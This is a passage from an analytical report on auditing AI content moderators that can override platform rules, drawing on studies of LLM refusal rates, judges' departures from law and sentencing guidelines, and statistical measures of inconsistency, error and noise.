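Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked much better. The examples were the participants' own answers, either as a bare yes or no or with the explanation each person had given. The figures below are average gaps from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

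| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The paper stresses the value of explanations, but the table shows a benefit only for GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better when trained on answers without explanations. Even the GPT-4o comparison is rough, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets and the two kinds of training covered partly different scenarios.

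The last row matters more for a platform. A model trained on exceptions to one rule also became more willing to make exceptions to others. When DiSorbo and colleagues scrambled the order of the six versions, the models' refusals matched people's less closely, so the models had learned something about which breaches are worse, rather than just to approve more often. This transfer is useful if a platform has only a few hundred explained decisions to train on, but a moderator that learns leniency from medical appeals might also apply it to a rule that the platform wants enforced without exception.

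Whose decisions a model learns from also matters. Meta's AI moderators were trained on the work of reviewers who mostly could not make exceptions, so the models have presumably learned to be equally strict.

A model that matches people's refusal rates can decide the same case differently from one run to the next. About 73 percent of people took back the torn shirt, so a model that matched them perfectly would take it back 73 percent of the time, and two runs on the identical case would disagree almost 40 percent of the time (2 × 0.727 × 0.273). The fine-tuned models ran at a default *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. At a temperature of zero, they mostly gave the same answer every time to a given version. For a moderator, the sensible target is the answer that careful people would reach after discussion, because copying the split among them would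 make users' outcomes depend on chance.

### GPT-5 and the federal judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) reran on GPT-5 an experiment that two legal scholars, Klerman and Spamann, had designed for judges. In the experiment, a woman is badly injured in a car accident while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she gets the full amount, but Kansas law at the time of the experiment capped such awards at $250,000. The judge decides only which state's law applies.

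The experiment varied three things:

- **The court.** A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a looser standard. Klerman and Spamann took it to mean the state where both people lived.
- **The place.** The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
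- **The people.** Either the injured woman or the driver came across as more deserving of sympathy.

Sixty-one US federal judges each decided one of the eight resulting versions, with 50 minutes to do it. They reached the result that the experimenters counted as legally correct 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and was correct in all 200 runs. (The runs show how steady one system is. They are not equivalent to 200 separate judges.)

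Posner and Saran also tested other models:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A departure rate can be misleading on its own, as GPT-4.1's 50 percent score shows. The model always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. It probably misread the Wyoming rule, but an auditor who saw only the score might think it was using its own judgment instead of following the rules.

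The judges' departures had a different pattern. Only 31 percent of them applied Kansas law, although it was the correct law in 46 percent of the cases they received. The natural explanation is that they disliked capping a badly injured woman's damages. The shortfall was 17 points under South Dakota's standard and 8 points under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran caution against calling all of this error. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and the legal materials in the experiment allow a court to depart from the state of residence for various reasons. A judge who did so may have been using discretion the law gave her. If so, the law did not require a single verdict, and she did not override it.

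That defence is not available in Wyoming. When the accident happened in Kansas and the injured woman was the sympathetic party, two thirds of the judges declined to apply the cap. When the driver was, every judge applied it. This is weak evidence of overriding, because each version had only about eight judges and sympathy made no significant difference over the whole experiment. Some judges may instead have mixed up the states.

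Posner and Saran leave open whether perfect compliance makes GPT-5 a better or worse judge. Legal realists hold that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that these departures help keep the law acceptable to the public. The finding is easier to apply to AI moderators. Capable models can apply a written rule very faithfully, so they are good candidates for producing the rule verdict, but a platform cannot assume that they will also notice when the rule should be overridden.

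### Sympathy for a defendant

Sympathy mattered more in an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). It reused materials, based on a real war-crimes appeal, that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges. An earlier decision supported upholding the conviction in half the cases and reversing it in the other half. The defendant was either a remorseful officer who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal.

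The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unrepentant man's conviction than the remorseful officer's, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o largely followed the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the earlier decision supported conviction and the defendant was the remorseful officer. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it only about 40 percent of the time.

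Posner and Saran then tried prompting GPT-4o to be less strict. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it acknowledged the officer's later good works but answered that they were no excuse. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and added arguments that the rule was good policy. However, it could describe the reasoning it did not use. They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five imaginary judges disagree, and it predicted that two of the five would also have let the officer off.

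The defendant's character did make a significant difference under one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. The paper describes this result as closer to the judges' behavior, but it also reports that the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

This is some reason to doubt that a sentence in a prompt, such as "you may depart from the rules when they defeat their purpose", will be enough to make a model do so. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4o is an old model and the earlier decision did not strictly bind the court, so a judge who went against it was not overriding a rule. Results for the later models were mixed. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one temperature setting and treated him no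 differently at another, while Gemini 3 Pro treated him no differently at either.

An AI moderator unmoved by sympathy might not be much better, because some concern for people in trouble would lead a moderator to notice that hospitals need the drugs in the Sri Lankan union's post. But the same concern could also lead it to excuse a charming rule-breaker and punish a rude one.

### Why a moderator that never overrides looks good

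A moderator that can override the rules but never does will do very well on most consistency checks. It makes no exceptions on either run of a repeated case, it doesn't grant exceptions to one group more readily than another, and its override rate stays at zero from month to month.

Suppose 20 posts in a batch of 1,000 break a rule but ought to stay up. Moderator A never overrides the rules, so it removes all 20 on every run. Moderator B has a 75 percent chance of leaving each one up on each run. Both apply the rules without error to the other 980 posts. On average, B gets 15 of the 20 right and A gets none. But two runs of B disagree on 7.5 of these posts on average (20 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25), while two runs of A always agree, so an audit that measured only inconsistency would rank A higher.

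The platform may want A. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness can be preferable where an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. If the platform does want A, it should say so and withdraw the moderator's power to make exceptions, because users who read that exceptions are possible will reasonably expect some.

If the platform does want exceptions, an audit has to count the ones the moderator failed to make. An auditor can adapt the six-version design of the shirt and flour scenarios by taking a post that breaks a rule and varying how much good it does or how slight the breach is. A moderator that uses its power sensibly should spare more posts as the case for sparing them gets stronger. If the share of posts spared stays at zero, that suggests the moderator is not using the power at all. If it stays at 30 percent, that would be worse, because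 the moderator would be making exceptions without regard to the reasons for them.

### Fixes and regressions

Counting the overrides a system makes or misses does not show whether they improve on the rules. A method called LEDGER offers a way to measure this. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, built it for a related problem. A model that reads only a platform's general policy makes mistakes in recurring edge cases, and when staff add rules to fix these mistakes, they tend to break decisions that were previously right.

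LEDGER leaves the policy text alone and adds a "playbook" of around ten short rules. A large model drafts the rules after studying the errors that a smaller model makes on a few hundred labelled examples, and the smaller model then uses the playbook to make decisions. The method compares each new decision with the one that the policy alone produced, and sorts it into one of four boxes:

| | New decision right | New decision wrong |
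|---|---|---|
| **Policy alone was wrong** | Fix | Miss |
| **Policy alone was right** | Preserve | Regress |

The change in accuracy depends only on two of the boxes:

change in accuracy = (fixes − regressions) ÷ number of cases

The playbook has two tiers of rules for each section of the policy. The model first checks rules that describe exceptions, and checks rules that describe violations only if no exception applies. If no rule fits, it falls back on the policy. Each rule also has conditions under which it does not apply. For instance, one exception covers swearing for emphasis or in playful affection, but not language meant to insult a particular person.

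Because the model cites a rule for each decision, the program can keep this score for every rule. It locks a rule only if at least 80 percent of the decisions citing it are right, at least 80 percent of the changes it makes are corrections, and it does not add to wrongful findings of hate speech about protected groups. The swearing exception corrected 19 decisions in training and made 3 wrong, so the program locked it. Another exception, for harsh complaints about migrants that fall short of hate speech, corrected 16 and made 8 wrong, so it went back for revision. The program deletes rules that the model never cites and most of those that do more harm than good.

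On new cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite making the decisions, the results were:

| Test | Cases | Fixes | Regressions | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 500 | 79 | 37 | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Social Bias Frames (implied prejudice) | 350 | 49 | 25 | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| Unfair-ToS (consumer contracts) | 350 | 46 | 9 | 75.1% | 85.7% |

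Badhe and Tiwari also tried a plain list of corrective rules on the hate-speech posts, without tiers and without testing the rules against cases that were already right. The list fixed 89 decisions but broke 96, so accuracy fell to 58.8 percent. LEDGER fixed fewer decisions, so the plain list would have looked better to anyone who counted only fixes.

It is less clear whether the two tiers caused the gain. In a third method, a model rewrote its whole list several times while looking at both its errors and its successes. This method reached 68.4 percent, almost the same as LEDGER. Much of the gain may come from checking new rules against decisions that were already right.

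A model that applies one of these exceptions is following a written rule, so LEDGER's results are not evidence about overrides. They do support the Oversight Board's advice to Meta that recurring exceptions should be written into the policy. The same scoring works for overrides if the rule verdict replaces the policy-only decision. A fix is then an override that corrects a bad result, and a regression is one that spoils a good result. Moderator A from the earlier example would have no fixes, no regressions and 20 misses, which reveals a fault that its perfect consistency did not show.

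Suppose an auditor assembles 1,000 posts with many hard cases among them. The rules call for removing 200, but a panel of experts thinks 60 of those should stay up. The moderator makes 40 overrides, all of them sparing posts, and the panel agrees with 25:

| | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Fixes | 25 |
| Regressions | 15 |
| Misses | 35 |
| Preserved | 925 |

Following the rules exactly would have produced 940 correct results, and the moderator produced 950. The net gain is (25 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or one percentage point.

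Ten overrides that were all correct would produce the same one-point gain, but here 15 of the 40 overrides made things worse. The calculation also treats every post as equally important. If the average wrong override does more than 1.67 times as much harm as the average correct one does good (25 ÷ 15), the moderator's overrides are a net loss. That could easily be so if the 15 include threats left up and the 25 mostly involve swearing. The gain could also be due to luck. If each override were as likely to be wrong as right, a moderator would still get at least 25 out of 40 right about 8 percent of the time. An auditor would want to test more than 1,000 posts before concluding that the moderator should be allowed to override the rules.

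### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The reliability of the four boxes depends on the judgment of the panel that fills them. In some fields, later events show whether a decision was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it. By law, the judge may consider only the risk of misconduct, which the paper defines as missing court or being arrested again, so "a good decision" has an unusually definite meaning.

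A judge who overrides the algorithm in order to release more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she chooses them. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 70 whom the algorithm rates as least risky. The measure is:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

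A positive number means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The second term is hard to get because the judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 70, and nobody knows whether they would have turned up in court. Depending on whether one assumes that all or none of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm comes out anywhere between 0 and 98 percent, a range too wide to be useful.

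The solution relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that judges see similar defendants, though they release different shares of them. For example, among defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff, judges who release 80 percent might see misconduct in 14 percent of those released, while judges who release 90 percent might see 16 percent (these numbers are invented). Extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate of 18 percent for the whole group, including the defendants who were jailed. Repeating this for different cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

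On this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70 percent of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an auditor who only counted overrides could not have distinguished the two groups of judges. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges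 also overreacted to vivid events. After a hearing in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

This evidence does not show how often an AI moderator's overrides would be mistaken. Bail judges depart from an algorithm's prediction, while an AI moderator would depart from a rule that people wrote, and a rule verdict is not a prediction. The best judges' advantage also came from facts that the algorithm did not have. An AI moderator that reads the same post and policy as the system producing the rule verdict has no such advantage, unless the platform also gives it context such as news of a medicine shortage.

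Auditors can still borrow the comparison with random exceptions made at the same rate. In the example of 1,000 posts, the moderator spared 40 of the 200 that broke a rule. Sparing 40 at random would have produced about 12 fixes and 28 regressions, a loss of 1.6 percentage points. The moderator made 25 fixes, so it has some skill in picking exceptions, even if the gain over plain rule-following is small.

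The variation among judges also points to a risk in relying on a single model. A court with many judges has some good ones, and a bad one can do damage only in her own cases, but if a platform uses one model everywhere, that model's judgement affects every post. An auditor should then look for variation between types of case, since a moderator could be good at medical appeals and very bad at political satire.

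### The harm that a removed post would have done

Moderators face a problem similar to the bail judges'. The platform can see some of what happens after a post stays up, such as users reporting it, a scam collecting money, or somebody turning up at a posted address, but nobody finds out what a removed post would have done. Any good the post would have done is also lost, such as bringing in medicine through a public appeal.

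An override that leaves a post up therefore provides some evidence about whether it was wise, but one that removes a permitted post destroys most of that evidence. If a moderator removes the post about the threatened doctor's daily routine and nobody attacks her, the removal may have saved her, or there may never have been any danger. A moderator could remove too many permitted posts for years without any event to correct it. Missed exceptions can also go uncorrected, because a removed post that would have been harmless looks the same as one that would have been dangerous.

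AI moderators are easier to compare than judges. Each defendant gets a decision from only one judge, but a platform can run any number of moderators over the same posts without acting on their decisions. It can then see exactly which posts each system would have left up, and compare systems at equal rates of leaving posts up. These trial runs don't show what the consequences of those decisions would have been.

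To estimate those, a platform could copy the bail study by randomly assigning rule-breaking posts to versions of the moderator that differ in leniency. It would record the harm from the posts each version leaves up, then extrapolate to a version that leaves everything up. A platform with a single model has no natural variation in strictness, so it would have to create some. That seems acceptable for mild spam or borderline swearing, but it would be indefensible for credible threats or child sexual abuse material, where mistaken exceptions do the most harm.

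Even where the experiment is acceptable, the harm may be hard to measure. Courts record missed court dates, but a platform will probably never learn that someone misused donated drugs after seeing an appeal. Moderation also has several legitimate aims, and Angelova and colleagues note that their approach is harder to apply where decision-makers may pursue more than one, as judges do in sentencing. The video of prisoners of war that Meta left up may have endangered the men in it and also helped to document a crime, but a count of harms would include only the danger. For exceptions like that one, auditors have to rely on expert panels instead, whose members may disagree, as the Oversight Board's did over the torn passport.

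## How judicial studies measure inconsistency between decision-makers

Disagreement between judges is usually hard to measure because a case normally goes to one judge, and nobody sees how a colleague would have decided it. Legal scholars have worked out how much one can still learn about this disagreement from records of who decided what. Their methods can also be used to compare moderators when little more than their overall rates is known.

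### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) distinguishes three things that critics of a court often confuse. *Inconsistency* is the probability that two judges chosen at random would decide a randomly chosen case differently. *Indeterminacy* is the share of cases in which the law does not require a particular result. *Error* is the share of decisions that conflict with a result the law does require.

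Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error all have counterparts for a moderator that can override rules. Some posts that break a rule should stay up, and some should come down. Others are indeterminate, meaning that either decision is defensible and neither counts as an error. Inconsistency is the only one of the three that an auditor can measure without deciding which exceptions are good.

Approval rates alone don't reveal how often two judges would decide the same case differently. Two judges who each side with the plaintiff in half of the same set of cases could agree on every case, disagree on every case, or, if both tossed coins, disagree on about half. A study that compared only their approval rates would find no difference between them in any of these situations, because both rates would be 50 percent.

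### What two override rates reveal

The rates do set limits on disagreement. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of cases in which two judges say yes, and let *x* be the share in which both do. One judge alone says yes in *p* − *x* of the cases and the other alone in *q* − *x*, so:

disagreement = (p − x) + (q − x) = p + q − 2x

Nobody observes *x*, but it cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. Putting the smaller rate into the formula gives the least possible disagreement, |p − q|. Nor can *x* be negative, and setting it to zero gives a maximum of p + q. If the two rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable. In that case *x* is at least p + q − 1, and the maximum is 2 − p − q. Together:

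|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

Suppose two moderators override the rules to spare 4 and 10 percent of posts. They disagree on at least 6 percent of posts, if the more lenient moderator spares everything the stricter one does, and on at most 14 percent, if they never spare the same post. If each chose posts independently at random, they would disagree on 13.2 percent (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.10), which is close to the maximum. The two rates are therefore compatible with either near-perfect agreement or no agreement about which posts deserve an exception.

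Researchers can check the method on the US Supreme Court because its justices vote on the same cases. From the 2000 to the 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. The bounds put their disagreement between 33 and 91 percent, and Fischman counted 41 percent. That is much nearer the minimum, as expected if the justices broadly agree on which cases are more liberal. Moderators may not rank cases in a similar order, since one might care mostly about medical need and another about political speech.

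Sorting the cases by type can narrow the range but never widen it. Suppose half of the posts are medical appeals and half are satire. One moderator spares 8 percent of the appeals and no satire, while the other spares no appeals and 20 percent of the satire. Their overall rates are still 4 and 10 percent, but now they must disagree on exactly 14 percent of posts.

All of this assumes that both decision-makers faced the same mix of cases, so the studies depend on random assignment. A platform can run two AI moderators on the same posts, so the bounds matter mainly for outside researchers, who usually can't do this, and for comparing human reviewers who each see different posts.

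### Asylum claims in New York

In a draft of the article, Fischman applied the bounds to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese nationals that the New York immigration court decided in 2003. He left out claims that people raised while fighting deportation, because the court may not have assigned those at random. Judges with at least 50 cases ruled for the applicant between 2 and 89 percent of the time, with their rates spread fairly evenly across that range.

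On these figures, two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8 and 51.7 percent of the claims. Even at the lower end, more than a quarter of claimants could have had a different result with a different judge. Fischman noted that his calculation of statistical uncertainty needed correcting, but he expected little change.

Some asylum applicants abandoned or withdrew their claims, and many studies drop such cases. Fischman counted them as refusals because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. Dropping them would have made strict judges look more generous. A similar problem arises if an AI moderator passes difficult posts to people and the auditor examines only the posts the AI decided itself. Two moderators could look alike on those posts because one of them passes far more to people.

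These bounds also make it hard to evaluate reforms. If a court changes its rules, the ranges before and after will typically overlap, so they can't show whether inconsistency rose or fell.

### The indeterminacy-error curve

When judges with comparable cases grant asylum at rates of 2 and 89 percent, either some of them are deciding cases wrongly or the law leaves many of the cases open. Fischman's *indeterminacy-error curve* shows how many decisions must be wrong for any given share of cases that the law leaves open, and vice versa.

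Let *a* be the share of cases in which the law requires a yes, and *d* the share in which it allows either answer. A judge who never errs must say yes at a rate between *a* and *a* + *d*. If a judge's rate is above this range, the difference is the minimum share of cases in which the judge wrongly said yes. If the rate is below the range, the difference is the minimum share in which the judge wrongly said no. Because *a* is unknown, the method uses the value of *a* that gives the lowest average error. Repeating this for each value of *d* gives the curve of lowest average error against *d*.

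For the two moderators with override rates of 4 and 10 percent, and equal numbers of posts, the arithmetic is short. If *d* is 6 percent or less, the best window fits between the two rates, and:

lowest possible average error = (6 − d) ÷ 2 percent

If every post has one right answer, *d* is zero and the two moderators must be wrong on at least 3 percent of posts on average. If either decision is defensible for 6 percent of posts, both moderators could have been right every time.

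If every claim in the asylum data had one right answer, judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, the minimum falls to 10 percent. Judges could have made no errors only if the law left at least 84 percent of the claims open. Errors here include mistakes of fact as well as law, since judges also had to decide whether to believe each applicant's story.

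The method is appealing because people with opposed theories of law can all accept the curve and then argue about where on it the court lies. But the curve gives only the minimum error. If two moderators each override the rules on 4 percent of posts, that minimum is zero, even if every one of those posts was a credible threat.

### Binding guidelines for federal judges

US federal sentencing has been a test of what happens when decision-makers get more freedom to depart from rules. Yang (2013) describes the history in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* Until the 1980s, judges could impose almost any sentence between the statutory minimum and maximum, and appeal courts hardly reviewed their choices. When researchers gave judges identical files in 1974, one defendant received three years from one judge and twenty from another.

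Congress responded by creating the Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines applied to crimes committed from November 1987. A judge places the crime on one of 43 levels and the defendant's record in one of six categories, which together determine a sentencing range in months. The top of the range exceeds the bottom by 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater. At first the range was binding. A judge could depart from it only for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and had to justify the departure to the appeal court.

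A judge who departs from sentencing guidelines resembles a moderator that must first reach a verdict under the written rules and may then override it. However, a sentence is a number rather than a yes or no. The guidelines also listed many of the permitted grounds for departure, so some departures were closer to applying a written exception than to overriding the rules.

The binding guidelines seem to have slightly narrowed the differences between judges. According to research that Yang cites, the expected gap between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87 to 3.9 months in 1988–93.

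### After *Booker*

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they made judges raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate and consider the range but could then choose another sentence. In December 2007, the Court gave judges more freedom. In *Gall*, it told appeal courts to defer to judges who went outside the range, and in *Kimbrough*, it let judges do so because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

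Ryan Scott, a legal scholar, made an early attempt to measure the effect by analyzing 2,262 sentences that ten judges in the Boston courthouse imposed between 2001 and 2008. In cases without a mandatory minimum sentence, the judge's identity explained 1.4 percent of the variation in sentence length before *Booker* and 8 percent after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. By then, the average sentences of the court's lenient and severe judges differed by more than two years. Some judges sentenced below the guideline range about as often as before, in roughly 16 percent of cases, while others did so in as many as 53 percent.

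Yang raised objections to this study. Ten judges in one building may not be typical, and differences between judges grew more in Boston than in the average court. The share of variation explained is also hard to convert into months in prison. Worse, Scott's result for the final period was not statistically significant, as he acknowledged.

Yang's own study covered the whole country. The Commission's sentencing data omit judges' names, so she matched the data with records that identify the judge. To check whether each courthouse assigned cases at random, she then tested whether defendants' sex, age, race, education or number of dependents differed from judge to judge. She dropped the courthouses that failed, which left 270,334 cases from 2000 to 2009 in the working paper.

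For each period, she estimated how much judges' average sentences varied around their courthouse's average, after adjusting for the crime and the defendant's record. The figures below are standard deviations. A value of 5 months means that a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gives a defendant a sentence five months longer than an average judge would. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh.

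| Period | Rules in force | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum | Rate of going below the range on the judge's own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000–Apr 2003 | Binding, deferential review | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003–Jan 2005 | Binding, strict review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005–Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
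| Dec 2007–Sep 2009 | Advisory, deferential review | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

In the version published the following year, which covered almost 400,000 defendants, Yang (2014) concluded that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory.

The working paper's figures support a doubling between the first period and the last, but *Booker* can't account for all of it. About half of the rise in sentence length came before the ruling, under the PROTECT Act of 2003, which gave judges less room to depart. Among cases without a mandatory minimum, the spread was almost the same just before *Booker* as in the final period. The last column fits the theory much better, since judges differed least in how often they went below the range when Congress restricted them most, and differed more each time their discretion widened. Wider discretion therefore seems likely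 to have led judges to use exceptions at more varied rates, but its effect on time in prison is less certain.

Prosecutors may also contribute to the differences in sentence length between judges. These differences shrink by a third or more in most periods, and by nearly half in one, when cases with mandatory minimums are excluded. Yang suspects that prosecutors decided when to bring such charges partly based on which judge had the case. A platform could similarly blame its moderator for differences that arise in the system that selects or routes the posts.

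*Booker* also applied to every judge at once, which leaves no comparison group. Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Federal Sentencing Disparity*, declined to estimate the ruling's effect partly because causation is so hard to establish in such a case. The bench itself was changing, and Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* went outside the range more often than their older colleagues. (Whether racial disparities grew too is a separate dispute.)

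A few very long sentences can inflate measures based on averages and squared differences, which is a concern for methods like Yang's. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, avoided this problem in *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* by comparing each judge's median sentence. Among 371,826 defendants sentenced between 2007 and 2011, it found statistically significant differences between judges in 95 of 154 courthouses. In Dallas, the median drug sentence ranged from 60 months for one judge to 121.5 for another. These results are good evidence of large differences, but TRAC did not study whether the differences had grown, and it cautioned that such differences are not automatically unwarranted.

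Wider discretion does not necessarily make judges less consistent with one another. Law360, a legal news service, reported figures from a Sentencing Commission study in which the spread between judges in Oklahoma City fell from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17. Over the same years, their sentences went from an average of 1 percent below the guideline minimum to more than 19 percent below it. This is only one city with six or seven judges, but it shows that judges can become more consistent while departing further from the guidelines, so an auditor cannot infer inconsistency from a rising override rate.

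### The end of most departures in 2025

The guidelines have since changed in a way that could badly mislead anyone who counts exceptions. After *Booker*, a judge could leave the range through a *departure*, which relied on grounds set out in the guidelines manual, or a *variance*, which relied on broader statutory factors such as the nature of the offence and the defendant's history. Judges had to calculate the range, then consider departures, then the statutory factors.

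The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2025) removed the middle step and deleted most of the departure provisions, effective November 1, 2025. It kept reductions for defendants who help prosecutors and reductions under early-disposition programmes. Judges had already been using departures less and variances more for two decades. A 2008 ruling encouraged the shift by holding that judges need not give advance notice of a variance.

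The amendment did not reduce judges' power. The Commission described it as "outcome neutral" and kept the deleted provisions in an appendix, and judges can base a variance on the same facts that would once have led them to depart. An analyst who tracked only departures would see them fall sharply in late 2025 and might conclude that judges had started following the guidelines. A safer measure is the share of all sentences outside the guideline range, whether the judge calls them departures or variances. Likewise, a platform that renames some of its overrides "contextual interpretations" should still have to count them as overrides.

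### Harsh judges, different judges and variable judges

Yang's figures, like most comparisons of judges, show how far judges differ in average severity. That is only one source of disagreement. In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of unwanted variation:

- *Level noise* comes from differences in overall severity. One judge gives longer sentences than another across the board.
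- *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting differences in how judges respond to particular kinds of case. Two judges may be equally severe on average, but one is harder on fraud and the other on drugs.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might decide the same case differently on another day.

If each kind is measured as a standard deviation, their squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

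Equalising judges' average severity can therefore reduce noise less than one would hope. If level noise is 3 months and the other two kinds together come to 4, total noise is 5 months. Making every judge equally severe on average would reduce it only to 4 months.

Partridge and Eldridge's 1974 experiment with identical files suggests that severity may indeed be the smaller part of the disparity. They found a few "hanging judges" and a few lenient ones, but concluded that most of the disparity came from judges who were neither. The cases were hypothetical, and judges may take less care when they read a file without a defendant in the room.

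Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a way to study this in real cases. People to whom Canada has refused refugee status can ask its Federal Court to review the decision. One judge considers whether they have an arguable case, and if so, a second judge holds a full hearing. Courts assign both judges more or less at random. In Norris's model, each case has a true strength *r*, and a judge approves it if:

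r > γ + ε

Here γ is the judge's usual threshold, which represents severity, and ε is an error that varies from case to case. A judge whose errors vary more is less consistent.

The second hearing makes it possible to distinguish a judge's generosity from her skill at picking strong cases. If two first-stage judges each let through 10 percent of cases, they are equally generous. If one judge's cases then succeed much more often in front of the same second-stage judges, she must be better at picking strong cases.

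Norris estimated that judges who approve the same share of cases would still disagree on 13.2 percent of them. Because approvals are rare in this court, that means an equally severe colleague would have rejected 58 percent of the average judge's approvals. The two figures imply an approval rate of about 11.5 percent, and two judges who approved cases at random at that rate would disagree on about 20 percent. The real judges were more consistent than that, but less consistent than one would want when a mistake could send someone back to persecution. They became more consistent with experience, especially in the first year.

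The result depends on ranking every case on a single scale of strength. In this model, a judge who consistently gives more weight than her colleagues to a factor such as religious persecution would appear to be making errors. The term ε therefore combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise. Norris thinks lapses in assessing individual cases are the more likely explanation, but calls the evidence for this only suggestive. Separating the two kinds of noise properly would require giving a judge the same case twice without the judge remembering it, which is hardly possible with people but easy with an AI model.

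Each kind of noise calls for a different remedy. If two moderators differ only in severity, the platform can adjust the threshold of one. If one spares medical appeals and the other spares satire, the platform has to decide which reasons justify an exception. If a single moderator gives different answers to the same post, the platform can run the moderator on the post several times and take the majority decision, though this won't correct a mistake the moderator makes every time.

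A platform that uses one AI model for every decision has no level noise or stable pattern noise between moderators, but the model still has its own severity and blind spots. The platform can measure these by comparing the model with another model or with the people who hear appeals.

### Whether inconsistency is unjust in itself

A more consistent court is not always a better one, even though it seems unfair for a person's fate to depend on which judge gets the case. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. A third judge then joins and decides every case correctly. Inconsistency rises from zero to 67 percent, because two of the three possible pairs of judges now disagree about every case. But if the judges share the cases equally, error falls from 100 to 67 percent.

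The example shows that less inconsistency does not always make a court better. Inconsistency could still be one injustice among several, which the new judge makes slightly worse while doing far more good. Some theorists, including the legal scholar Peter Westen, deny that inconsistency is itself an injustice. Suppose a crime deserves five years, and one defendant gets five while another gets ten. On Westen's view, the second defendant is wronged by the five extra years. The first defendant's shorter sentence is merely evidence that something went wrong, and the second defendant would be wronged just as much if everyone had received ten.

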